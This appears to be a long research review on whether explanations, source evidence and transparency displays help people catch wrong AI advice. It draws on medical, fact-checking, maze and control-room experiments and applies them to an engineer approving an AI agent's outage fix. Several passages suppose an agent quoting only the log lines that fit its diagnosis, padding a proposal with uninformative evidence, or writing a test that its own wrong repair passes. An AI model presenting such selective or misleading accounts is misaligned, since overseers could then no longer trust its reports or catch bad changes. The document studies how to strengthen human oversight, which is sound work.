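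Radiologists did worst with the ranked list when the advice was wrong, choosing its incorrect top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options feel like a complete set, so doctors stop looking for others. For an approver, this would mean that naming rival causes does not by itself make a proposal safer. The comparison is rough because GPT-4's top answer was wrong in seven of the 20 cases in the list format but only four in the step-by-step format, and the seven errors may have been harder to spot.

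Dermatologists also gained from explanations in one study, though an earlier one had found no clear benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) showed 76 dermatologists 16 images of skin lesions and asked whether each was a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. The dermatologists first worked with the AI's predictions alone. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images and predictions with an explanation that named the visible features behind each prediction and outlined them on the image. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

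The earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), tested similar explanations on 116 clinicians. Their accuracy was 72.3% with the AI but no explanations and 73.2% with explanations. They agreed with the AI's wrong predictions 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% with explanations, and their trust in the AI's decisions rose by about 18%.

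In the 2025 paper, Chanda and colleagues offer several reasons for the different results. The later AI was more accurate (86.5% on test images, up from 81%). Participants did not have to rate their confidence and trust during the task, and they saw only the explanation the AI was most certain of, whereas the earlier system listed every feature it detected. These reasons are plausible, but practice may also have contributed to the gain, because the explanations always came in the second session and no group saw the predictions alone twice. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors rarely remember medical images they have seen before, which makes memory of particular lesions a less likely cause.

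The 2025 paper does not report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI predictions, but its counts allow an estimate for the 25 dermatologists who wore an eye-tracking device. With explanations, they agreed with the AI in 355 of 400 decisions, up from 342 without them, and made about nine more correct diagnoses. Since there were only two possible answers, they must have agreed with about 11 more right predictions and two more wrong ones. That is roughly the mix expected if they simply agreed more often with an AI of this accuracy. The other 51 dermatologists, tracked by webcam, gained 3.2 points in accuracy while their agreement with the AI hardly changed. That looks more like better judgement, though the agreement counts cover fewer than half of their decisions.

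Other medical studies add little support for explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image that influenced its prediction, but this last increase was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice, so an explanation that merely made people more likely to agree with the AI would also have improved their accuracy.

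### Why the results differ

The following summary covers the experiments in which right and wrong advice can be compared. For the radiologists, it compares the short answer with the step-by-step argument.

| Study | Participants | Followed right advice, without → with explanation | Followed wrong advice, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 240 members of the public | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
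| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 clinicians | Not reported | 63.0% → 67.9% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 47 radiologists | 81–90% → 91–94% | 25–31% → 30% |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | 40 people | 62.5% → 89.2% | 72.5% → 52.5% (left uncorrected) |

Only Cohen and colleagues' logic questions show a clear fall in how often people followed wrong advice (last column). In the other studies, either explanations made no significant difference or the published figures show no clear improvement.

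The AI's accuracy probably explains more of the variation in overall accuracy than any other factor. Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as its users, and explanations brought no gain. In the car-price, radiology and 2025 dermatology experiments, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, and overall accuracy rose. The AI in the 2024 dermatology study was also more accurate than its users, but the gain was negligible. Still, a company whose agent diagnoses outages better than a tired engineer should expect explanations to improve overall accuracy, whether or not they help anyone catch a bad fix.

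It is less clear whether the type of task matters. Bansal and colleagues used logic questions from the same test as Cohen and colleagues but found no gain from explanations. Bansal and colleagues' comparison group already saw the AI's confidence, which may have provided some of the warning that a weak argument would otherwise give. Cohen and colleagues' groups were small, so chance may also have inflated their result. It is hard to say how far logic questions are a special case until someone repeats the experiment with more people and the same comparison group.

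The dermatology and radiology results suggest that ease of checking doesn't by itself determine whether an explanation helps, though neither tests this cleanly, because the AI's accuracy or the order of the sessions changed along with the explanation. A dermatologist can see within seconds whether an outlined feature is there, but explanations of this kind coincided with a gain in only one of the two studies. A radiologist needs longer to check a 190-word argument, yet the argument did better than the shorter output. *Show me the evidence* (2026) paired explanations with source documents, so readers could check the AI's account against something outside it.

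Expertise has not reliably protected people either. In the 2024 dermatology study, clinicians with more experience of examining lesions under magnification gained slightly more from explanations, and those who rarely did so lost accuracy. The 2025 study measured experience in years and found no such relationship. The hospital clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study did not recover from biased predictions even when the explanations exposed the bias. Experts may need to know the AI's particular weaknesses in addition to their own subject. None of these specialists had to keep a live system running while they decided, unlike operators in control-room simulations.

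### Explanations only when trust is low

If explanations mainly make people more likely to accept an AI's answers, it might make sense to show them only to people who accept those answers too rarely. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors choosing between diagnoses. Participants answered each question, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of ten.

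The doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. An explanation shown only when trust was at four or below reduced rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and raised accuracy on those decisions by 10% to 19%. Showing an explanation every time worked less well and lowered the doctors' accuracy.

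When trust was above eight, Srinivasan and Thomason instead showed one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong. This cut the acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23% and made final decisions more accurate. A forced ten-second pause after the advice also reduced overreliance, even though it gave people no new information. Participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so some of the benefit may have come from the wait. Each group was small, with 20 doctors or 30 members of the public.

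On-call engineers would be hard to help this way. The participants learned the correct answer within moments of every decision and reported their trust each time, while an engineer may never find out whether a rejected restart would have worked. Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately estimate trust from behaviour alone. An agent could list reasons for doubt under every proposal without measuring anyone's trust, but in the experiments such warnings helped less when they always appeared. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting participants made worse decisions with constant warnings than with none.

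## Experiments with evidence the approver can inspect

An explanation gives the approver the agent's interpretation of the evidence. A proposal can also include the evidence itself, such as log lines and graphs, so the approver can look for signs that the diagnosis is wrong. Experiments on showing people the evidence mostly use general-knowledge questions, fact-checking or puzzles, and only some compare people's decisions with and without it.

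### Adding sources to an answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately and together. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Every question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictitious AI system that was wrong half the time. Some answers appeared alone, while others had a paragraph of explanation, three links to relevant web pages, or both.

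The percentages below are the researchers' own, and d′ and c follow from them.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ arise because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers looked more plausible than its right ones. Sources raised d′ by about 0.5 and hardly changed c, which is what an approver would want from an addition to a proposal. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer. Adding explanations to sources left d′ nearly the same but raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

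Even with the best of these displays, people accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers, partly because they rarely opened the sources. Participants opened a link for only 22% to 28% of the answers that had any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open one. Those who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the gap in accuracy may be because those who clicked were more careful in general. Links also made participants more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong (5.43 out of 7, up from 4.92), although most of those answers were wrong too.

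The experiment also offers some evidence on whether a bad explanation can alert people to a wrong answer. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. The contradictions may have helped, but the difference rests on only three questions, and participants still usually accepted answers that the explanations disproved.

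People may also miss an AI's error when a source they can inspect contradicts it. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each reviewed three AI recommendations for everyday decisions. One recommendation broke a requirement in the participant's instructions, and another contained a factual error that a supporting source contradicted. Six people spotted the broken requirement, and only one spotted the factual error. Zheng and colleagues dropped factual errors from their main experiment because so few people would have found them. The sample is tiny, but an approver likewise has to check some parts of a proposal against facts already in view and others against another page.

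### Documents one click away

*Show me the evidence* made the material easier to reach by putting it on the same screen as the advice. Its 208 participants reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw the verdict (true or false), the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened evidence documents when clicked. One group got no explanation, another read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. Everyone saw right and wrong verdicts at both high and low certainty.

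Participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, much as an approver chooses between accepting a fix and investigating further. The pilot had asked people whether the claim was true, but they concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

After each decision, participants marked which information they had based it on. They marked the evidence for 67.8% of decisions, the AI's explanation for 51.8%, its verdict for 41.1% and its certainty for 31.0%. Only three people never opened a document. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study had clicked far less often, and the researchers suggest that putting the documents on the same page reduced the effort. They add that the explanations referred directly to the documents, and that fact-checking may have felt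 more serious than answering general-knowledge questions.

People's reports that they used the evidence do not establish that it improved their decisions. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment has no comparison between deciding with evidence and deciding without it. It does measure what an explanation adds when the evidence is already at hand:

| Shown with the evidence | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ | c | Opened every document |
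|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 | 57% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 | 55% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, and d′ was close to 1 in all three groups. That is far better than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the improvement to the evidence. These participants also lost nothing by being cautious, because choosing "do more research" took them straight to the next claim. An engineer who makes the same choice has to do the research while the shop loses sales.

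The last column may matter more to an approver. People with an explanation were much less likely to read everything, but they reported basing their decisions on the evidence about as often as people without one (64.8% and 71.0% for the two explanation groups, compared with 67.8%). The explanations quoted from the documents, so participants may have counted a quotation as evidence. That did no measurable harm here, but it could if an agent quoted only the log lines that fit its diagnosis. The researchers warn that selective quotation could be very persuasive. Participants who trusted the AI more also tended to use the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29), so the people most inclined to believe a bad proposal may be the least likely to check the evidence for it.

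### Making a mistake easy to see

The difference between links and documents on the page fits the theory that people check advice when checking takes little effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested that theory in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, helped by a simulated AI that named the right exit 80% of the time. For some participants, the AI also drew its route. When the AI chose the wrong exit, the route always went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

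The drawn route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. On 50 by 50 mazes, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. The researchers had also expected a benefit at 25 by 25, so a task may have to be quite laborious before a visual aid changes people's behaviour.

They then gave the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. People with the list accepted more wrong exits than people with the drawn route, and about as many as people with no explanation. The list contained everything needed to find the mistake, but following it square by square was tedious. For an on-call engineer, 1,840 timeout messages are rather like the list, while a graph of connections with the 13:55 release marked is closer to the drawn route.

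In a small follow-up, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, with or without a drawn route. In the last experiment, people put a higher cash value on the AI's help when the maze was hard and the route was easy to follow.

In these mazes, a wrong route had to cross a wall, so complete evidence always contained a visible error. Evidence from an incident carries no such guarantee. For example, a graph of 500 busy connections shows no such error even when the diagnosis it supports is wrong. The blue marking also required software that could already detect the illegal step. An operations tool that detects errors that reliably could send the proposal back to the agent before anyone has to review it.

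### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed that a decision aid should withhold its recommendation, set out the evidence for and against each option, and leave the choice to the person. The hope is that people will weigh several options instead of looking for reasons to accept the recommended one.

Two experiments from 2024 tested this idea and got different results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues asked 302 people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for and against it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but not the prediction. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. When it was wrong, people who saw its prediction gave the same answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for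 people who saw evidence on every price. When it was right, they gave a different answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 24.4%. These rates give a d′ (a measure of how closely agreement with the AI tracked whether it was right) of 0.28 with the prediction and 0.61 with the evidence on every price. The two groups took about the same time.

If approvers changed their behaviour in the same way with an agent that is right 80% of the time, then per 100 proposals they would wrongly reject about five more right ones and catch about four more wrong ones. This would be worthwhile if a wrong approval did more than about 1.3 times the harm of a wrong rejection, which is usually true of changes to a live system.

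A third group saw the evidence about the AI's predicted price but not the prediction itself. When the AI was wrong, they chose its price about as rarely as the group with evidence on every price, but when it was right, they chose a different price 41.3% of the time. Many found the evidence hard to interpret and relied on their own knowledge of houses instead. Removing the recommendation therefore did not help by itself, because people also needed to see how the evidence related to each option.

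Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. His 375 participants estimated the probability that each of four people in Germany earned more than the median income. He scored the estimates by their squared error, so lower is better, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. Participants who could press buttons to see the evidence on each side scored 0.230, those who saw only the AI's estimate scored 0.173, and those with no help scored 0.200. The differences were not statistically significant. Only 63% of the people with buttons opened both sides every time, and they took about ten seconds longer per estimate than people with no help.

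The buttons do not fully explain the disagreement, because another of Kornowicz's groups saw all the evidence immediately and also did not do significantly better than people working alone (0.185). His AI was barely more accurate than its users, and the scores were noisy because each person made only four estimates. Le and colleagues had no group working without AI, so their result shows an advantage over one way of presenting a recommendation, but not that the evidence improved on unaided judgement.

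A remediation proposal is a recommendation, so the approver always receives one. A company could show the evidence for each rival cause before revealing the proposed restart, or it could list the rival causes under the proposal. Benk and Miller tested something close to the list in their word-puzzle experiment, by giving some people both a recommendation and tools for exploring other interpretations. This group's response criterion, c, was 0.21 lower than that of people without AI, almost the same shift as with a recommendation alone. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who had only the recommendation. Sensitivity, d′, did not differ significantly between the groups. Rival causes listed under a proposal may come too late to undo the proposal's influence.

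### Engineers reviewing machine-written patches

A software patch resembles a remediation proposal because it is a specific change, and a reviewer can inspect the code and test results before accepting it. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals reviewed fixes for four real security flaws in open-source Java projects. After exclusions, the researchers analysed 93 participants' answers. Each flaw came with two patches by different language models. Participants knew that both patches compiled and passed the relevant tests, and they chose the better one and explained why.

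Besides wanting a correct patch, participants preferred one that made clear how it fixed the flaw, kept the program's existing behaviour and looked easy to install. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the two patches and an AI the other, and let them choose again. Some switched to the supposedly human patch, though most ignored the information.

This experiment cannot show how well reviewers catch a bad patch. The researchers had checked by hand that every patch worked, and participants had to pick one of the two, so nobody could approve a bad one. Preferring clear explanations was therefore harmless here, but it could have led reviewers to choose a bad patch if that patch had been better explained.

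*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) followed programmers at work as they used a tool that suggests code changes in response to reviewers' comments. Programmers accepted 10.7% of actionable suggestions in one trial and 10.5% in another, in which the reviewers no longer saw the AI's patches. These approval rates do not measure how many of the accepted patches were correct. Research on automated program repair has long paid little attention to the reviewer. Iannone and colleagues cite a survey of 260 studies up to 2018, fewer than 7% of which involved human participants.

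An experiment to measure how test results affect reviewers would need to include wrong patches that pass their tests and hide the results from half of the participants. Researchers in this field call a patch that passes the relevant tests "plausible", because passing does not prove that it is correct. A passing test is useful only to the extent that wrong patches fail it. For example, an agent that blames the proxy and writes the test for its own repair may test whether checkout can open a connection after a restart. That test can pass in the first few seconds after the restart even when a slow query is the real cause.

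### What would look different in the checkout outage

The useful evidence about the checkout outage is whatever would change if the diagnosis were wrong. Some of what an engineer could look at is the same under both causes:

| Observation | Faulty proxy | Slow query |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in use at the proxy | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| "Timed out waiting for connection" in the log | Very frequent | Very frequent |
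| Connections on which the database is running a query | Few | Nearly all |
| Longest-running query | Seconds | Minutes |
| Services holding the connections | Checkout, refunds and gift cards | Mostly checkout |
| When connections began to build up | No link to a release | Soon after the 13:55 release |

An agent that has settled on the proxy could fill its proposal with the first two rows, but they have a likelihood ratio of about 1. Adding fifty more timeout messages would make the list look more thorough without changing the ratio.

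The third row is much more informative. The proxy counts a connection as busy when it has lent it out, while the database counts it as busy only when it is doing work. Suppose, using invented figures, that the database is idle on most connections in 90% of the cases where a restart is right and in 10% of those where it is wrong. An idle database would then raise the probability that the restart is right from 80% to 97%, and a busy one would lower it to 31%. A single line comparing the two counts would help the approver more than everything the agent chose to show.

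The release time is weaker evidence if the team updates checkout several times a day, because there will often be a release shortly before an outage, whatever caused it. The timing is stronger evidence if the connections began to build up within minutes of this release and had been steady after earlier releases.

When the agent chooses which evidence to show, an approver can infer little from what is missing. If a proposal has no line for the longest-running query, there may have been no slow query, the agent may not have checked, or it may have checked and judged the result irrelevant. If every proposal about connection exhaustion had to include that line, the approver would know where to find it. However, a fixed list of required evidence covers only the causes its designers thought of.

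Even when people see evidence on every option, that evidence can point to the wrong one. For one house in Le and colleagues' experiments, all the evidence favoured a medium price and the evidence against a high price was strong. Every participant chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

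## Control-room simulations of reasoning and predicted outcomes

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have run experiments that resemble an approval decision more closely than quizzes or mazes do. An operator receives a plan from an automated adviser, has a minute or less to check it, and accepts or rejects it. The adviser is usually right, and the researchers know when it is wrong. They vary how much of the adviser's reasoning and forecasts the operator can see, which they call transparency.

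### Three levels of transparency

Many of these displays follow a model that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. The model divides what an adviser can reveal into three levels, each with a rough counterpart in a remediation proposal.

| Level | What the operator sees | Closest parts of a remediation proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The adviser's goals, intentions and proposed action | The bare proposal: stop the checkout errors by restarting the proxy |
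| 2 | The reasoning behind the advice | The written explanation, and the evidence the agent relied on |
| 3 | The projected outcome of following the advice, with its uncertainty | Predicted effects and blast radius |

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) varied transparency and confidence together in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. They treat stated confidence as separate from Level 3, even though Level 3 includes uncertainty, because a probability does not show how the adviser works.

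The model's levels describe the agent's own view of the situation, so they include only evidence the agent used. They leave out a database count that the agent never looked at, although that count may be what the approver most needs.

Experiments usually add predicted outcomes to a display that already shows the agent's reasoning. All 17 experiments reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) built the more transparent display by adding to the less transparent one. They therefore cannot show how a forecast affects someone who has not also seen the reasoning.

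### A choice between two vehicles

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have run many of the recent experiments, using variations of one task. The participant decides which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area, based on how soon each would arrive, how easily others could spot it, and how much fuel it would use. The importance of each factor changes from mission to mission, and hazards such as thunderstorms alter the figures. A program called the Recommender compares the vehicles and proposes one as Plan A. The participant accepts it or chooses the other vehicle, Plan B.

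The Recommender sometimes leaves out a hazard or gets its effect wrong. For example, it may add only 10 minutes for a storm that delays a vehicle by 14. The map always shows the correct figure, so a participant who checks it can find the mistake.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 193 students and local residents 120 missions of up to a minute each. Everyone saw the Recommender's final scores for the two vehicles. Half also saw which hazards it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each, which the researchers class as Level 3. To find the storm error on this fuller display, participants had to compare a 10 on the graph with a 14 on the map. Within each half, the Recommender was right 65% of the time for some participants and 90% of the time for others.

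Participants scored a hit only if they accepted a right plan and also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. Hit rates averaged 94% with the fuller display and 88% without it. A less reliable adviser reduced hits only with the sparser display. The fuller display also cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds.

The fuller display did not help people catch wrong plans. With the 90% adviser, participants rejected 65% of wrong plans when they could see the calculations and 67% when they could not. Gegoff and colleagues did not report d′ or c, and neither can be calculated from the published rates because the study used a strict definition of a hit.

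People with the fuller display correctly rejected 76% of wrong plans from the less reliable adviser and 65% from the more reliable one. The researchers had planned this comparison, but their broader test for an interaction between display and reliability was not significant. The more reliable adviser, at 90%, also gave each person at most 12 wrong plans to catch, so individual scores were noisy.

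If the pattern is real, a plausible explanation is that people who expect good advice have less reason to check it, however easy checking is. Gegoff and colleagues favour this explanation, but they did not track where participants looked, so they could not rule out that participants read the calculations and misunderstood them. In the maze experiments, making mistakes easier to see did reduce overreliance when the maze was hard.

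A more reliable agent can be safer even if engineers check it less. If approvers caught mistakes at the same rates as these participants, 8.4 wrong fixes per 100 proposals would get past them if the agent was wrong 35% of the time, and 3.5 would if it was wrong 10% of the time.

### The same information without a recommendation

These displays might work better if people had to draw their own conclusions from them, as Miller proposed for decision aids in general. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students. One group saw no added information, a second saw the final scores, and a third also saw how the program had calculated them. Everyone completed 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without.

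Participants chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without. Among participants with a recommendation, the added information raised accuracy to 91%, from roughly 85% for those who didn't see it. Without a recommendation, participants who saw the information scored 86%, not significantly better than those who didn't. When the effect of the information was compared directly with and without a recommendation, there was no significant difference, so the evidence that it helps more alongside a recommendation is suggestive at best.

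The researchers also used signal detection to analyse the missions that included a recommendation. The added information increased d′, with values between 1.97 and 2.53, and made participants more inclined to agree. The main analysis combines hits and correct rejections into overall accuracy, so readers cannot tell from the 91% how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice.

People did scrutinise the information slightly more when they had no recommendation. They correctly judged whether it was accurate on 94% of missions, compared with 93% with a recommendation. The difference was statistically significant but too small to make up for losing advice that was usually right. In Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, withholding the prediction helped people avoid the AI's mistakes, but that AI was wrong about half the time, so people had less to lose by not seeing its predictions.

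### Details behind a button

A product can also show a short proposal and let the approver choose when to open the reasoning. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. Participants completed 50 missions with a sparse display, which showed only how the Recommender weighted the three criteria, and 50 with a full display of its calculations. For another 50, they chose which display to use.

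The 73 students in the first experiment chose the full display on 39% of missions, although it added no waiting time, and 12 of them never chose it. The 88 students in the second experiment could open it with a click at any point. They did so on 43% of missions, and 21 of them never opened it. In both experiments, decisions were no more accurate when students could choose the display than with either fixed display.

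In the first experiment, participants tended to choose the full display on missions they had rated as more difficult. They rated each mission before seeing the advice, and the missions on which they then chose the full display had an average difficulty of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. Higher stakes made almost no difference. Participants chose the full display on 40% of missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus, and on 37% of the rest.

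That result matters for showing a blast radius, which could improve judgement if it prompted engineers to check dangerous proposals more carefully. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment with a similar task, found more checking and more correct rejections when the stakes were higher. The later experiment manipulated the stakes in the same way and found neither effect. The stake in both experiments was a small cash bonus, so an engineer who sees that refunds and gift cards depend on the proxy might react more strongly.

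The comparison between the two fixed displays covers each of the four measures separately. The table below also includes an analysis in which Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones from their group.

| Study | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | 88% → 94% | No significant change | Not reported | Not reported |
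| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, first experiment | 88% → 92% | No significant change | No significant change | −0.30 → −0.48 |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, second experiment | Higher | No significant change | No significant change overall | No significant change |
| Six experiments pooled | Higher | No significant change | Higher | More negative |

The first of the 2025 experiments comes close to a pure shift in bias. If an approver with a d′ of 1.8 moved from a c of −0.30 to −0.48, for example, they would approve 92% of right proposals instead of 88%, and 34% of wrong ones instead of 27%. If 80 proposals in 100 are right, that means approving about 2.5 more right ones and 1.3 more wrong ones per 100. The change would increase total harm if approving a wrong proposal is more than about twice as harmful as rejecting a right one.

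The pooled result is more favourable, because when d′ rises and the correct rejection rate stays the same, people recognise more good advice without accepting more bad advice. A company would restore service sooner in some outages, but its engineers would approve as many wrong fixes as before.

### When more reasoning means more agreement

Other experiments with similar tasks had worse results. According to a summary by Tatasciore and colleagues, *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) found that greater transparency made people more inclined to agree, lowered their correct rejection rate and reduced their sensitivity.

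Two further studies by the Western Australian group, one on competing tasks and one on time pressure, found higher sensitivity together with a stronger bias towards agreeing. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from people accepting correct advice more often. Greater transparency did not offset the harm that a competing task or a short deadline did to people's decisions. An on-call engineer often faces both, for example when colleagues ask for updates while shoppers cannot pay.

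In a separate review for Australia's defence science agency, Bhaskara noted that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome. Van de Merwe and colleagues were more positive. In six of their 17 experiments, people responded to an adviser's proposals. Three of the six reported that people used the proposals better with more transparency, and none found a heavier workload. Responses were slower in one experiment, faster in two and no different in another.

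van de Merwe and colleagues also found no experiment in which transparency made decisions less accurate. That is hard to reconcile with the summary of Bhaskara and colleagues' results, because the review cites the same paper. The choice of measure may explain the disagreement, since overall accuracy can rise even as people catch fewer mistakes. The reviewers could not settle such questions by pooling the numbers, since some of the experiments reported few statistics or none.

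An explanation can also tell people how an adviser works before they start using it. In a ship-collision avoidance experiment, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked 72 students to steer a simulated ship with help from a program called Caskade. When it recommended a turn, it was right 87.5% of the time. The researchers explained in advance that Caskade weighed safety, efficiency and the rules for passing other ships. Participants then had eight seconds to act on each recommendation.

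In an earlier version of the experiment, Caskade had not taken the passing rules into account. Between that version and the new one, overall compliance with its turn recommendations rose from 66% to 72%, while compliance with wrong recommendations fell from 85% to 68%. Both changes are improvements, but Caskade's formula had changed along with the instructions, and each person saw only four wrong recommendations. Participants were still very poor at telling good advice from bad, following 72% of correct turn recommendations and 68% of wrong ones (d′ of about 0.1).

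### Advice built on faulty data

In the vehicle experiments, the adviser made arithmetic mistakes with correct data. An operations agent can also reason correctly from wrong data, for example if one of its metrics arrives several minutes late. *Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) studied this kind of failure in simulated air traffic control at Delft University of Technology.

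The 16 participants were students and staff who knew the display from earlier work, but none was a professional controller. When they selected an aircraft, a circular diagram showed every combination of heading and speed it could take. Triangles marked the combinations that would bring it too close to another aircraft, and the combinations outside them were safe. This kind of display shows the operator the range of possible manoeuvres, rather than only the one the automation recommends.

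The triangles could be wrong because they used positions that the aircraft broadcast, while the main screen used radar. In half of the measured scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one, which put its triangle in the wrong place. A gap that looked safe could then lead to a conflict. As a result, three of the four pieces of advice in each of these scenarios were wrong.

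All participants could in principle spot the fault by comparing the triangles with the radar picture. Eight of them also had explicit links between the two, so that clicking on a triangle highlighted its aircraft and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice. If they did neither, the automation would have carried it out.

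In complex traffic, significantly more participants with the links than without them identified the aircraft with the bad position and explained what was wrong with it. Borst and colleagues judged this from what participants said aloud while they worked. In simpler traffic, the links made no significant difference to diagnosis.

Better diagnosis did not clearly improve decisions. Both groups accepted much of the wrong advice. The group with links rejected more of it, but the difference was not significant. Only three people rejected all or nearly all of the wrong advice, two with links and one without. The two with links were among the few who mainly clicked on a suspicious triangle to find the aircraft. Most of the others pointed at one aircraft after another, which takes longer in crowded airspace.

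This is partly because accepting advice did not always mean agreeing with it. Participants could steer an aircraft only after the automation had offered advice about it, whether they accepted or rejected that advice. Ten of the 16 used the Accept and Reject buttons mainly to take control, and often accepted a manoeuvre before replacing it with their own. Accept was also above Reject, which may have encouraged them to accept. Borst and colleagues therefore warn that the acceptance counts are a poor measure of whether people noticed the fault.

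An engineer could do the same with a restart, approving it to gain a few minutes while looking for the real cause. A log of button presses would record a false approval even though the engineer understood the problem. The restart would still cut off payments in progress, so approving first and investigating afterwards is safe only if the action does little damage and is easy to undo.

The experiment also suggests that a proposal about the checkout outage would be more useful if it linked each of the agent's claims to its data source and showed where two sources disagreed. The proxy and the database keep separate counts of busy connections, much as the radar and the broadcasts gave separate positions. These links and comparisons could help an engineer notice that the diagnosis was based on the less informative count. The Delft results are weak evidence for how large that benefit would be,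 because each group had only eight people.

### From vehicles to live services

The tendency to check a reliable adviser less is likely to carry over to engineers reviewing remediation proposals, since it depends on how people allocate attention and not on anything particular to vehicles. The exact rates are much less likely to carry over. In the vehicle task, Plan B was right whenever Plan A was wrong, so a participant who rejected bad advice had the correct answer. An engineer who rejects a restart still has an outage and may have no other plan. That makes rejection harder and may lead engineers to accept doubtful proposals that a student in the study would have rejected.

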